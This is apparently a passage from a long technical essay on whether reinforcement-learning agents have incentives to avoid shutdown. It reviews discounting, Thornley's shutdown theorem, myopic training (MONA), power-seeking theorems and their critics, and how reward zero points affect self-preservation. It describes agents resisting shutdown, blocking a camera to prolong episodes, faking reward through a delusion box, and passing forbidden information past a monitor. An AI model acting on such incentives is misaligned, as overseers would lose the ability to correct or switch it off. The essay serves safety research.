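With hyperbolic discounting, the agent contradicted its own plans at only one of the eleven values of k that Lamont and colleagues tried, k = 1.8. There it took the small reward at every step while always planning to start on the long route at the next one. The agent was short-sighted at lower values of k and far-sighted at higher ones, although a higher k should make delayed rewards count for less. The result shows that this kind of procrastination can happen, but it is weak evidence about when it will.

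They also tried a discount function that makes the agent more patient as it ages. The weight of a reward at time t is t^(−β), where t counts from the start of the agent's life and β is a constant above 1. The agent took small rewards for about the first 100 steps and then gradually switched to the long route, without departing from its plans. If the pump discounted like this with β = 2, the value of its survival would be about 10.5 at step 10 and about 1,000 at step 1,000. A safety test on a new machine could therefore be badly misleading about how the machine would behave later, even if nobody had altered it.

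It isn't clear whether any of these curves describes today's language models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and various sums 1 to 60 months later. A hyperbolic curve closely fitted GPT-4o's choices, and hyperbolic fits improved as models got larger. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) ran a similar test with later payments of roughly $25 to $85, and most of its models, some of them quite small, didn't respond to delay and payoff in the orderly way that discounting predicts. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) also uses such choices, and treats the stability of a model's discounting across contexts as something researchers have to check. These tests involve money, so the answers may reveal little about how a model would weigh its own continued operation in the middle of a task.

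### Patience and the shutdown button

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. This link between patience and survival doesn't depend on a particular discount curve.

A patient agent here will give up some utility at an earlier step for a large enough gain at a later one, and will turn down an earlier gain if the later loss is large enough. Thornley also assumes, among other things, that the agent can compare any two prospects and that its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.

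Suppose the agent would rather keep running past a certain point than be shut down then. Because it is patient, it would make some sacrifice now for a bigger gain after that point, and it prefers this trade to continuing without it. By transitivity, it prefers making the trade to being shut down without having made the sacrifice. If the agent would rather be shut down, a mirror-image argument shows that it would make a sacrifice to bring the shutdown about. If it is indifferent, both conclusions follow. A more patient agent will make a larger sacrifice now for the same later gain.

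Thornley gives the example of an agent whose goal is to discover facts. To be even modestly useful, it should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. But then it would also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step, if staying on let it discover 101. An agent with a constant discount factor γ would make this trade with a γ of only about 0.5. An agent with no patience would be safer in this respect, but it would care only about the next step. Since every action begins a new step, Thornley expects it to appear to be "flailing wildly".

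The theorem concerns how much an agent would be willing to give up to control the button, and interfering with the button may require a larger sacrifice than that. Thornley sees ensuring that it does as the key problem for anyone who relies on impatience. The theorem also leaves open whether the agent would make the sacrifice to stay on or to be shut down. Thorstad objects to an earlier theorem in the same paper on the grounds that a request to shut down is itself evidence that carrying on could go badly. The objection matters here too, because if an agent cares about the harm it might do later, the request should make its future look worse, and patience would then give it more reason to stop.

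### Agents that look only a short way ahead

If patient agents are harder to shut down, designers could try building less patient ones. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent that acts indefinitely but only plans N steps ahead. It would never develop new capabilities that take more than N steps to produce a net benefit, which should make its actions easier for people to interpret. Mistakes in its reward function about the distant future would do no immediate harm. Holtman adds that people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness if it ever came into open conflict with them.

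Suppose the pump plans ten steps ahead without discounting. Survival is always worth 10 tanks to it, because its horizon moves forward with it. It would sacrifice only 0.44 tanks to remove a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, compared with 49.75 for the pump with γ = 0.99. But if it knew its owner was about to switch it off after the current step, it would sacrifice up to 9 tanks to prevent that. A short horizon therefore reduces the incentive to prepare slowly against an unlikely shutdown much more than the incentive to resist an imminent one.

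A short horizon also leads the pump to neglect its motor. It would burn the motor out for 11 tanks, even if it could otherwise have worked for another ten years. Its owner presumably wants the motor protected, and a longer horizon would give the pump an incentive to protect it.

One response is to have people judge the later effects of an agent's actions. In *MONA*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues train an agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's judgement of how useful that action will be later. What happens later doesn't affect the score. In effect γ is 0, so without the overseer the pump would burn out its motor for any immediate reward above 1. A human overseer can raise that threshold to 501 by adding 500 points for keeping the motor intact.

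Farquhar and colleagues prove that this training gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. Their experiments concern reward hacking, where an agent scores well in a way its designers didn't want, but one of them resembles a shutdown problem. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in. With a long enough horizon, the agent pushes one block in front of the camera so the episode continues and it can score twice. An agent trained on one step at a time, with good foresight from the overseer, pushes in a single block as intended. When the overseer's foresight is less accurate, the agent needs a somewhat longer horizon to do the job well, but there is still a range of horizons at which it does so without blocking the camera. This is a toy environment in which the best policy can be calculated,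 so the result is much better evidence of the incentive than of what a large model would do.

The main drawback of Farquhar and colleagues' method is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with their method. In January 2025 they advised against using it for the systems of that time, whose risks they considered limited, and proposed it for systems with strongly superhuman abilities.

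Short-sighted training also gives incomplete protection. If the overseer's score depends on actual outcomes, the agent can regain an incentive to plan several steps ahead. When researchers based the score for a loan-application task on what a frozen copy of the model later decided, the agent again learned to pass along forbidden information without a monitor detecting it. Short-sighted training also removes only one source of long-range aims, since a model might get them from other parts of its training.

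If long-range planning makes agents useful, developers have a strong incentive to build it in anyway. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose legally prohibiting developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They argue that testing is unlikely to reveal whether such an agent would deceive people or thwart their control.

Another approach keeps the long horizon but removes the preference for a longer life. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect as many coins as possible in the time they had, while choosing at random between shorter and longer games. In one of Thorstad's examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary learner presses the button and collects both coins on the grid. A neutral agent presses it only some of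 the time, and would do so even if the extra steps were worth a thousand coins. Thorstad calls the missed reward a safety tax, and argues that people should want agents to prefer to run longer when they can use the extra time to do good.

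## Theorems that count how many goals favour staying on

If we know an agent's reward function and discount factor, we can work out how much it would give up to keep running. Often we know only which states it can reach and that one of them is shutdown. We can then ask how many possible reward functions would make staying on the better choice. The best-known answer is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which appeared at a conference in 2021. Its theorems depend on the layout of the environment and on a way of counting reward functions that critics dispute.

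### What the agent can do, apart from what it wants

Suppose a robot is sitting on its charger. It can switch itself off for good, or it can roll into a hallway that leads to a kitchen, a library and a workshop. After one step in the hallway, it enters one of the rooms and stays there for ever. The off state and the three rooms are therefore absorbing states.

Every state has a reward, including the off state. The off state's reward expresses how good it is for the robot to be off, according to the goal in question. This reward can have any value, just as a room's can, whereas the burnt-out pump always got 0.

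Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its visit distribution. This is a list of how often the agent will be in each state, in which a visit t steps from now counts as γᵗ of a visit. At γ = 0.9, the robot's lists look like this:

| Plan | Charger | Off | Hallway | Chosen room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to a room | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 8.1 |

To get the return of a plan, we multiply each entry by that state's reward and add up the results. The lists themselves don't depend on the rewards, so they separate what the robot can do from what it wants. If it switches off, only one list is possible. If it enters the hallway, there are three, one for each room. (Turner and colleagues can ignore any list that would never be the single best one under any reward function. If the robot could move between rooms, for example, alternating between two of them would never be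 strictly better than settling in one.)

They then define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, V*(s, γ) is the return from state s under the best policy for R, and E is the average over the reward functions we are considering. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor at the front turns it into an average per step.

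Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. In the off state, the robot can collect only that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so the off state has a POWER of 1/2. From the hallway, it can pick the best of three rooms. The largest of three such draws averages 3/4, so the hallway has a POWER of 3/4 for any discount factor.

A move that leads to a state with more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal for just a third of random reward functions because it's a detour for the rest.

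POWER also depends on which reward functions we average over. If they all reward only the off state, no other state has more POWER. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that didn't depend on a particular set of goals, so they compared each reward function with reshuffled versions of itself.

### Reshuffling the rewards

One possible goal gives the off state a reward of 10, the kitchen 6, the library 3 and the workshop 0. If the robot cares only about its long-run average reward, it should switch off. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states. The off state gets the 10 in 6 of them, and a room gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call the full set of these assignments an orbit.

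The general argument swaps rewards between states. Whenever switching off is best, exchanging the off state's reward with the kitchen's makes going to the kitchen best instead. This swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so every reward function in the orbit that favours switching off has its own counterpart that favours staying on. Swaps with the library and the workshop produce more reward functions that favour staying on.

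Staying on is optimal for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour staying on as favour switching off. This definition allows ties. If every state has the same reward, for example, reshuffling the rewards changes nothing and neither choice is better. Turner and colleagues therefore add a condition, roughly that staying on offers strictly more options, under which the reverse claim is false.

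The advantage of this method is that nobody has to say how likely each goal is. But it weights every reassignment equally, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some than others.

For agents that discount, the theorem also needs a strong symmetry. The lists possible after staying on must include a relabelled copy of the list for switching off. The robot's lists don't meet this condition, because the off state has an entry of 9 and no room has an entry above 8.1. If the robot could also stay in the hallway for ever, the hallway would have an entry of 9 too, and the theorem would apply at every discount factor. Turner and colleagues say such symmetries are hard to satisfy.

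A result is much easier to prove for agents that maximise average reward. The charger and the hallway then no longer matter, since no finite number of steps affects the average, and each plan amounts to staying in a single state forever. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can settle in at least three such states, then for any one of them, most reward functions make it optimal to settle in a different one.

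This theorem applies to more than shutdown. It also implies that a robot with an average-reward goal will tend not to settle in one particular spot in the middle of a room. The robot can still pass through that spot, but it can't leave the off state once it has entered, so an agent that tends not to end up in the off state must tend not to enter it at all. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches one "game over" screen, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of other final states. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's usual score.

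### A worked count

To get an actual percentage, we need to say how likely different rewards are. Suppose again that we draw every state's reward independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and let there be k rooms. Call the off state's reward r, the hallway's h and the best room's m. The charger's reward is the same either way, so we can leave it out. The two returns are then:

- Switch off: γr + γ²r + γ³r + … = γr/(1 − γ)
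- Go to the best room: γh + γ²m/(1 − γ)

If we multiply both by (1 − γ)/γ, staying on is better when

r < (1 − γ)h + γm

The right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1. Since r is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, the chance that it's below some number x is just x. So the chance that staying on is better equals the average value of the right-hand side. On average h is 1/2, and m, the largest of k draws, is k/(k + 1). This gives

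chance that staying on is optimal = (1 − γ)/2 + γk/(k + 1)

With three rooms, the chance is 50% as γ approaches 0, 62.5% at γ = 0.5, and 75% as γ approaches 1.

The rooms hardly matter to a very short-sighted robot. It compares the reward for being off with the reward for being in the hallway, and either is equally likely to be higher. Even with an unlimited number of rooms, the chance that staying on is better can't exceed (1 + γ)/2, which is 55% at γ = 0.1. So a short horizon removes the tendency to stay on without creating a tendency to switch off, and about half of all very short-sighted robots would still stay on.

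The count changes much more if there is a reward for switching off. Suppose the robot gets a one-off payment of 1 when it enters the off state, which is the most that any state can pay in one step. After the same rescaling, this adds 1 − γ to the left-hand side of the inequality. With three rooms, staying on is then optimal for the following shares of reward functions:

| γ | No payment | Payment of 1 for switching off |
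|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 15% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 73.8% |
| Near 1 | 75% | 75% |

For a patient robot, a reward of 1 for switching off is tiny compared with the rewards it expects later, so it rarely changes the decision. At γ = 0.5, the same reward makes switching off the better choice for most of the robots that would otherwise have stayed on. Knowing that most goals favour staying on is therefore little help in predicting how many still would if switching off were rewarded, because that depends on how patient the agent is and how large the reward is.

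### Resources, and agents that don't optimise

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, had already proved some results about instrumental goals without counting reward functions. They divide the universe into regions. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, and needs resources for many of its actions. Some plans, which they call cheap lunches, yield more resources than they use, such as building solar panels that eventually collect more energy than it took to make them.

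Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, but could get resources there that would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could. Then every optimal plan extracts resources from that region. The same is true if the agent cares about the region, but less than about what it would gain elsewhere. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) finds this plausible but unsurprising, since people who care little about the welfare of coffee beans grind them every morning.

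Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the model can represent self-preservation only crudely, for example with a rule that the agent loses all its useful actions if some region enters a certain state. The agent isn't part of the universe it acts on, so a modeller has to specify by hand what happens when the agent dies.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the counting argument to agents that don't choose optimally. It covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of each outcome. Suppose that whenever a setting makes the procedure favour death, n different swaps would make it favour something else, and that these swaps never produce the same setting twice. Then every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour survival as settings that favour death.

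They illustrate this with a simplified Pac-Man, in which the player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, and a player who maximises utility dies in two of them. A player who always picks the *worst* outcome also dies in two. One who picks at random, ignoring the utilities, survives two times out of three.

This makes the theorem very general, but it also weakens the link with self-preservation as an instrumental goal. The random player has no reason to survive, and usually survives only because it is alive in two of the three outcomes. So we can't conclude that a procedure values survival, even as a means, just because it survives under most settings. The theorem also has exceptions, such as a player that runs into the ghost whatever its setting. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will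 be easier to retarget, because people want to direct useful systems towards many different tasks.

### From possible goals to trained agents

Training rewards some behaviour, and the agent ends up with whatever goal that process produces, not one assigned by reshuffling numbers. Krakovna and Kramar try to account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023).

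Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns something equivalent to a reward function, which may differ from the one its designers used. They call the set of all reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal the training-compatible goal set. In the game CoinRun, for example, designers reward an agent for reaching a coin that is always at the end of the level. The goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end fit this training equally well. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

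Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on. They assume that it can't get back to any state it visited in training. Training therefore doesn't constrain how the agent values the states it can now reach, including shutdown. Swapping the rewards of two of these states gives another goal that fits the training just as well, so the earlier counting argument still applies. If there are n states that the agent can keep returning to, and it's patient enough for repeated visits to be worth more than a single one, then at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown.

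With n = 3, that's 75%, the same as for the patient robot. But in Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent receives the shutdown state's reward only once, and no reward is negative. This makes shutdown much less attractive than in Turner and colleagues' model, where the agent receives that reward at every step. If the robot received its off state's reward only once, the share of random reward functions that favour staying on at γ = 0.5 would rise from 62.5% to 95%.

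Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and hope future work will relax them. The two that seem least likely to hold in real systems are that training picks a goal uniformly at random from those compatible with it, and that the new situation is completely cut off from training. If designers had shut the agent down many times during training and rewarded it for cooperating, training would constrain how the agent values shutdown. Some of the swaps would then produce goals that are incompatible with training, and the proof would fail.

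### Objections to the count

Thorstad raises three objections to Turner and colleagues' argument. One, which Thorstad calls premise shifting, is that the theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. A tendency to avoid shutdown might explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that an agent would try.

Turner and colleagues do conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad considers two ways to get there from the theorems and finds a gap in each:

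- An agent might take resources to keep its options open. But Gallow has argued that disempowering people could close off options, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Wanting to keep options open also doesn't mean wanting it enough to cause a catastrophe.
- An agent might seek power as such. But in these theorems, power is just being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek it in order to help humanity or save the whales.

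This seems right as a criticism of the larger argument. It matters less for self-preservation, because the theorems are most directly about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues themselves say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

Thorstad's objection about threat durability does affect the result on shutdown. The shutdown state can be replaced with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, Turner and colleagues' own theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

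We can see the effect with the robot. Suppose that instead of switching off, it can enter any one of d harmless absorbing states, each with its own random reward. For γ near 1, only the best absorbing state matters, and all k + d of them are equally likely to be the best. The chance that the robot goes to a room is therefore

k/(k + d)

With three rooms and nine harmless states, this is 25%, down from 75% with a single off state.

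Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept the result, designers can easily remove the danger by teaching their agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, they give up the method of counting states and can no longer conclude that agents avoid shutdown just because it's a single state.

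I think a defender would do better to accept the second horn and rely on a different argument, because the problem arises even if no one builds a Dreamland.

The count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. For example, splitting "off" into nine states according to the colour of a light on the robot's casing would reverse the count without changing anything important about the choice.

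One repair is to count only differences that matter for the agent's goal. If the goal concerns the number of paperclips in the world, all the sheep-counting states are equally good, so Dreamland counts as one outcome, while an agent outside it can bring about many. But this requires an assumption about what agents care about. Tarsney holds that results that depend on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals.

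Tarsney's own argument about survival avoids the problem because it compares sets of options without counting states. Adding Dreamland doesn't affect the argument, as long as an agent outside Dreamland could also count sheep.

The remaining objection is that reshuffled rewards don't affect what an agent does. Thorstad describes an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most reshuffled versions of these values would favour staying on, but this agent acts on the values it has, so it shuts down.

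A defender could say that the agent might easily have ended up with the reshuffled values. Thorstad replies with the example of a person who meets an old lady and can help, rob, blackmail or murder her. The person values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three-quarters of the ways to reshuffle these numbers favour a crime, the same share as for the patient robot with three rooms, but nobody would conclude that a decent person had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. Upbringing and moral understanding make some values much more likely than others, and Thorstad expects training to do the same for capable machines.

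Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is the best reply, because it explains how an agent could easily have had different values. If nothing in training bears on shutdown, training can't favour one set of values over its reshuffled versions. Most people's upbringing, by contrast, has a lot of bearing on robbery. So the disagreement is largely about how far training covers the situation in which the agent faces shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar's assumption is fairly natural for a small agent that has only played CoinRun, but much less so for a language model, whose training text covers nearly every area of human knowledge and includes plenty about switching off machines.

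Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), argues that a smart enough AI wouldn't necessarily do what its designers meant, because it could know what people want without wanting it. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

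### Turner's later doubts

In the dissertation, Turner concludes from the theorems that the vast majority of objectives would give a higher score to plans that avoid shutdown, and that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. Turner has since become much more doubtful about applying the theorems to trained systems.

The main problem is inferring a trained agent's goals from its reward function. In a footnote to their 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli say they use "reward function" somewhat loosely when they treat it as a description of what a trained agent wants. In reinforcement learning, reward determines how training adjusts a network, but the finished network doesn't necessarily try to get reward, especially in situations unlike its training. Turner later judged that the original paper on optimal policies makes this mistake very strongly, and came to regret spending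 thousands of hours proving power-seeking theorems.

In the 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner also rejects prominent counting arguments that training will produce deceptive AI. Those arguments concern deception rather than shutdown, but they too use the number of possible goals to predict what training is likely to produce.

Turner questions what the theorems apply to, not whether the proofs are correct. He still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that represent goals internally and use them to plan. For the count to apply to such a system, changing the reward in training would have to change its internal goals in a corresponding way. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that this might happen, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change her priorities.

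## How the zero point of reward decides whether an agent avoids its end

Turner and colleagues let the off state have any reward, but most reinforcement learning gives the absorbing state at the end of a run a reward of 0, as with the burnt-out pump. This is mainly for convenience, because the same formula for return then covers tasks that end and tasks that don't. For example, the endless sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, … has an undiscounted return of 3, the same as a run that earns 1, 1 and 1 and then stops.

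But the convention also determines how good the end is compared with everything else. Whatever the task, if every step of running earns a positive reward, stopping immediately is the worst possible outcome, because 0 is less than any sum of positive numbers. If every step earns a negative reward, stopping immediately is the best possible outcome.

### Death as missing probability

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved a version of this for AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. AIXI can learn any computable environment, but no computer could run it. After each action, it receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward.

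AIXI's model of the world gives each possible next percept a probability, and these probabilities can add up to less than 1. Suppose that after some action the model gives one percept a probability of 0.7, another 0.2, and all the rest 0. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that the agent dies, since an agent that receives no percept can't take any more actions.

Their Theorem 5 connects this definition to the absorbing state. For any environment with missing probability, we can build a second environment in which the agent enters a death state with that probability and then gets a reward of 0 forever. Every policy has the same value in both environments, because the death state adds only zeros to the sum. An agent can therefore act as if death were worth 0 even if nothing in its model represents death.

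The next two theorems are about an agent that already knows its environment. Martin and colleagues assume that rewards stay within fixed limits and that at least one available action has a nonzero value. They separately examine what a learning agent comes to believe about its own survival.

- **Theorem 7:** If rewards are never negative, the agent won't take an action that is certain to kill it immediately. That action is worth 0, and some other action is worth more.
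- **Theorem 8:** If rewards are always negative and a certainly fatal action is available, the agent will take one. Every action that isn't certainly fatal is worth less than 0.

Lowering all rewards by the same amount can make an agent accept a risk of death, even if every reward stays positive. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent that can earn 1 safely at each step, or try for 2 with a one-in-two chance of dying before it gets the reward. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If we subtract 0.6 from both rewards, playing safe is worth 0.4 and taking the risk is worth about 0.47, so the agent risks its life at every step even though the safe option still gives a positive reward.

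Wyeth and Hutter doubt that missing probability has to mean death. They think it is equally natural to read it as ignorance about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match the chance of dying. This is a reasonable objection to the interpretation of AIXI, but it doesn't affect ordinary reinforcement learning much, because the designers specify when a run has ended and the reasoning behind Theorems 7 and 8 requires only that the end counts as 0.

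### Why adding a constant changes the choice

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the ranking of the policies stays the same. If the task can end, a policy that lasts T more steps gains c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), so a positive constant favours policies that last longer and a negative one favours policies that finish sooner. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) point out in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that subtracting a large enough constant makes it optimal to finish as quickly as possible, while adding a large enough one makes it optimal to avoid finishing.

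At γ = 0.9, the pump won't burn out its motor for a reward B of less than 10 tanks. Suppose we add a constant to every reward it receives while running, including B, but leave the reward for being burnt out at 0.

| Constant added to each reward | Value of B above which the pump burns out its motor |
|---|---|
| +1 | 19 |
| 0 | 10 |
| −1 | 1 |
| −2 | −8 |

In the last row, the pump would destroy itself even if doing so carried a penalty of 7, because each further step of running now reduces its total reward by 1.

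To fix this, we also have to shift the reward for being off. If we subtract b from every reward, each step after the end should count as −b, for a total of −b/(1 − γ). De Asis and colleagues prove that this correction preserves the ranking of policies, so the pump's threshold goes back to 10. In Martin and colleagues' model, the reward for death is implicit, so it stays at 0 when the other rewards shift.

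### A pit and a distant exit

A designer who wants an agent to leave a maze quickly might charge it 1 for every step. Suppose the exit is worth 20 and is d steps away, and there is a pit one step away. Both end the run, and there's no discounting. The returns are:

- Pit: −1
- Exit: 20 − d

The exit is better than the pit if it is up to 20 steps away, and equally good at 21. If the exit is 22 or more steps away, the agent jumps into the pit. In general, the pit is better whenever the exit is more than 20 steps further away than the pit. Discounting makes the problem worse here. At γ = 0.9, the agent prefers the pit if the exit is 13 or more steps away.

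If we add 1 to the reward for each step, the agent gets 0 for walking and goes to the exit however far away it is. If we add 2 instead, the agent earns 1 for each step and never leaves, because it can eventually earn more than 20 by walking in circles. The maze is the same in all three cases. The designer could also put an explicit penalty on the pit, but would have to work out how large it needs to be.

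### Step costs and survival bonuses in practice

Simulated robots can behave similarly. Researchers often end a run when a walking robot loses its balance, since this usually speeds up training. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows that in a simulated pendulum task with negative rewards, ending runs early created a false optimum, where the best nearby strategy was to end the run and avoid further negative rewards. One fix is an "alive bonus", a positive reward for every step before the end. Many benchmark tasks have one, but the paper argues that earlier work hadn't sufficiently stressed the danger of combining early endings with negative rewards.

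An alive bonus can cause the opposite problem. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that is supposed to move forward. Without discounting or information about the time left, one agent learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for staying alive.

The designers of these tasks chose the bonus deliberately. In imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of from a given reward, the bonus or cost can get in by accident. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, examined a popular method in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. The agent earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator takes for the expert's. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a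 step came from the expert, two common formulas for the reward are:

- −log(1 − D), which is always positive and so works as a survival bonus
- log D, which is always negative and so works as a step cost

The first formula can fail by rewarding a detour more than the expert's route. Suppose an expert walks from a start to a midpoint and then to a goal, which ends the run. An agent can copy this, or it can go back to the start once and repeat the first step. With Kostrikov and colleagues' figures and γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06. The agent gets almost no reward for the step back, but it gets the reward for the first step twice.

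They also ran Hopper with an untrained discriminator that gave D = 0.5 at every step, so the agent got the same positive reward whatever it did. It still reached about a third of the expert's score. The agent had no demonstrations to learn from, so the score must have come from the incentive to keep the run going. This is good evidence that an agent can appear to have learned a task when it has mostly learned to keep the run going.

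A third formula allows rewards of either sign, but it tends to give negative ones early in training, when the discriminator can easily recognise the agent's clumsy behaviour. Agents then commonly learned to finish early instead of imitating the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues addressed this by learning a reward for the absorbing state too, so that finishing could be good or bad depending on what the expert did. *DERAIL* (2020) later built two diagnostic tasks around this problem. In both, an agent can end the run early or continue until the time limit, but each step earns +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending early should do badly on the first and well on the second.

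Learning a reward from people's preferences can also leave its zero point undetermined. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) analyses a case where adding a constant to the learned reward doesn't change how well it fits the preferences. If runs can differ in length, this constant can determine whether ending a run is optimal. One remedy is to include the zero-reward steps after the end, and another is to make every run the same length.

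During training, a language model ends its own run by producing a marker that closes its response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes several methods that penalise long responses, including one whose penalty grows the further a response goes past a set length. These methods resemble the maze's penalty for each step, but they give the model a reason to finish a response, which is very different from a reason to let someone switch it off.

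### When the clock stops the run

Researchers also stop runs because time is up, usually to reset the environment and give the agent more varied experience. The agent could have carried on, so its future rewards shouldn't count as 0. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), a software interface for training environments, therefore distinguishes termination, where the value of the future is 0, from truncation, where the training algorithm uses an estimate of what the agent would have earned. The paper's example is a car that has to complete a fixed number of laps. If the finish line is a termination, crashing just after it doesn't affect the agent's reward, but if it's a truncation, the agent has an incentive to drive as though the race will continue.

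Suppose we train the pump in runs of ten steps at γ = 0.9 and tell it how many steps are left. If the cutoff counts as a real end, survival is worth about 6.5 tanks at the first step and only 1 tank at the last. If it counts as a truncation and the value estimates are accurate, survival is worth 10 tanks at every step. Training code that mislabels a truncation as a real end could therefore teach the pump to give up its survival for a small immediate reward near the end of a run.

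Pardo and colleagues saw both kinds of behaviour in Hopper. When they treated a 300-step limit as a real end and told the agent how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the finish to gain extra distance, though it would have fallen if the run had continued. When they instead estimated the future reward beyond each cutoff, an agent trained in runs of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

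A short training run doesn't necessarily make an agent short-sighted, because what the agent learns about protecting its future depends on whether the training algorithm treats the run's cutoff as the end of that future.

### An agent whose only goal is to survive

Even when the zero point leads a reward maximiser to avoid its end, it usually has something to do besides survive. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a case where maximising reward amounts to surviving. The agent resembles AIXI and gets rewards between 0 and 1. A "delusion box" lets it alter its own observations, including the reward signal. The environment can also rewrite the agent's code.

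They compare this agent with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. In the special case they consider, the only possible replacement for the reward maximiser's code is a very simple program that always gets a reward of 0, and the agent can fake its reward without losing any real information about the world. While its code is intact, its best option is to set the box to give a reward of 1 at every step. It therefore gets 1 exactly when the survival agent does, so the optimal versions of the two agents behave identically.

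Ring and Orseau argue that reward maximisers in the real world could behave this way under reasonable circumstances. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that they do not completely prove that such agents would use the box. The result also depends on what the agent is maximising. An agent that seeks knowledge still needs to survive, but faked observations teach it nothing, so Ring and Orseau conclude that it can't be reduced to a survival agent.

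The zero point matters here as well. If rewards run from −1 to 0 and the replacement program still gets 0, the agent has no reason to protect itself, because the box can give it at most 0, which is what it would get after losing its code.

Martin and colleagues tentatively propose a safety measure: giving an agent negative rewards so that it destroys itself once it is capable enough, instead of improving itself until it becomes dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to self-destruct would be difficult. But if the highest possible reward is 0, an agent that learns to fake its reward can get 0 forever without dying, so it no longer has an incentive to self-destruct.

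Ring and Orseau's agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, and it already gets the maximum of 1 at every step. Unlike the pump, it can't be tempted to give up its future for an immediate reward, because no reward can be larger than the one it already gets.

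## Penalties large enough to keep a reward maximiser viable

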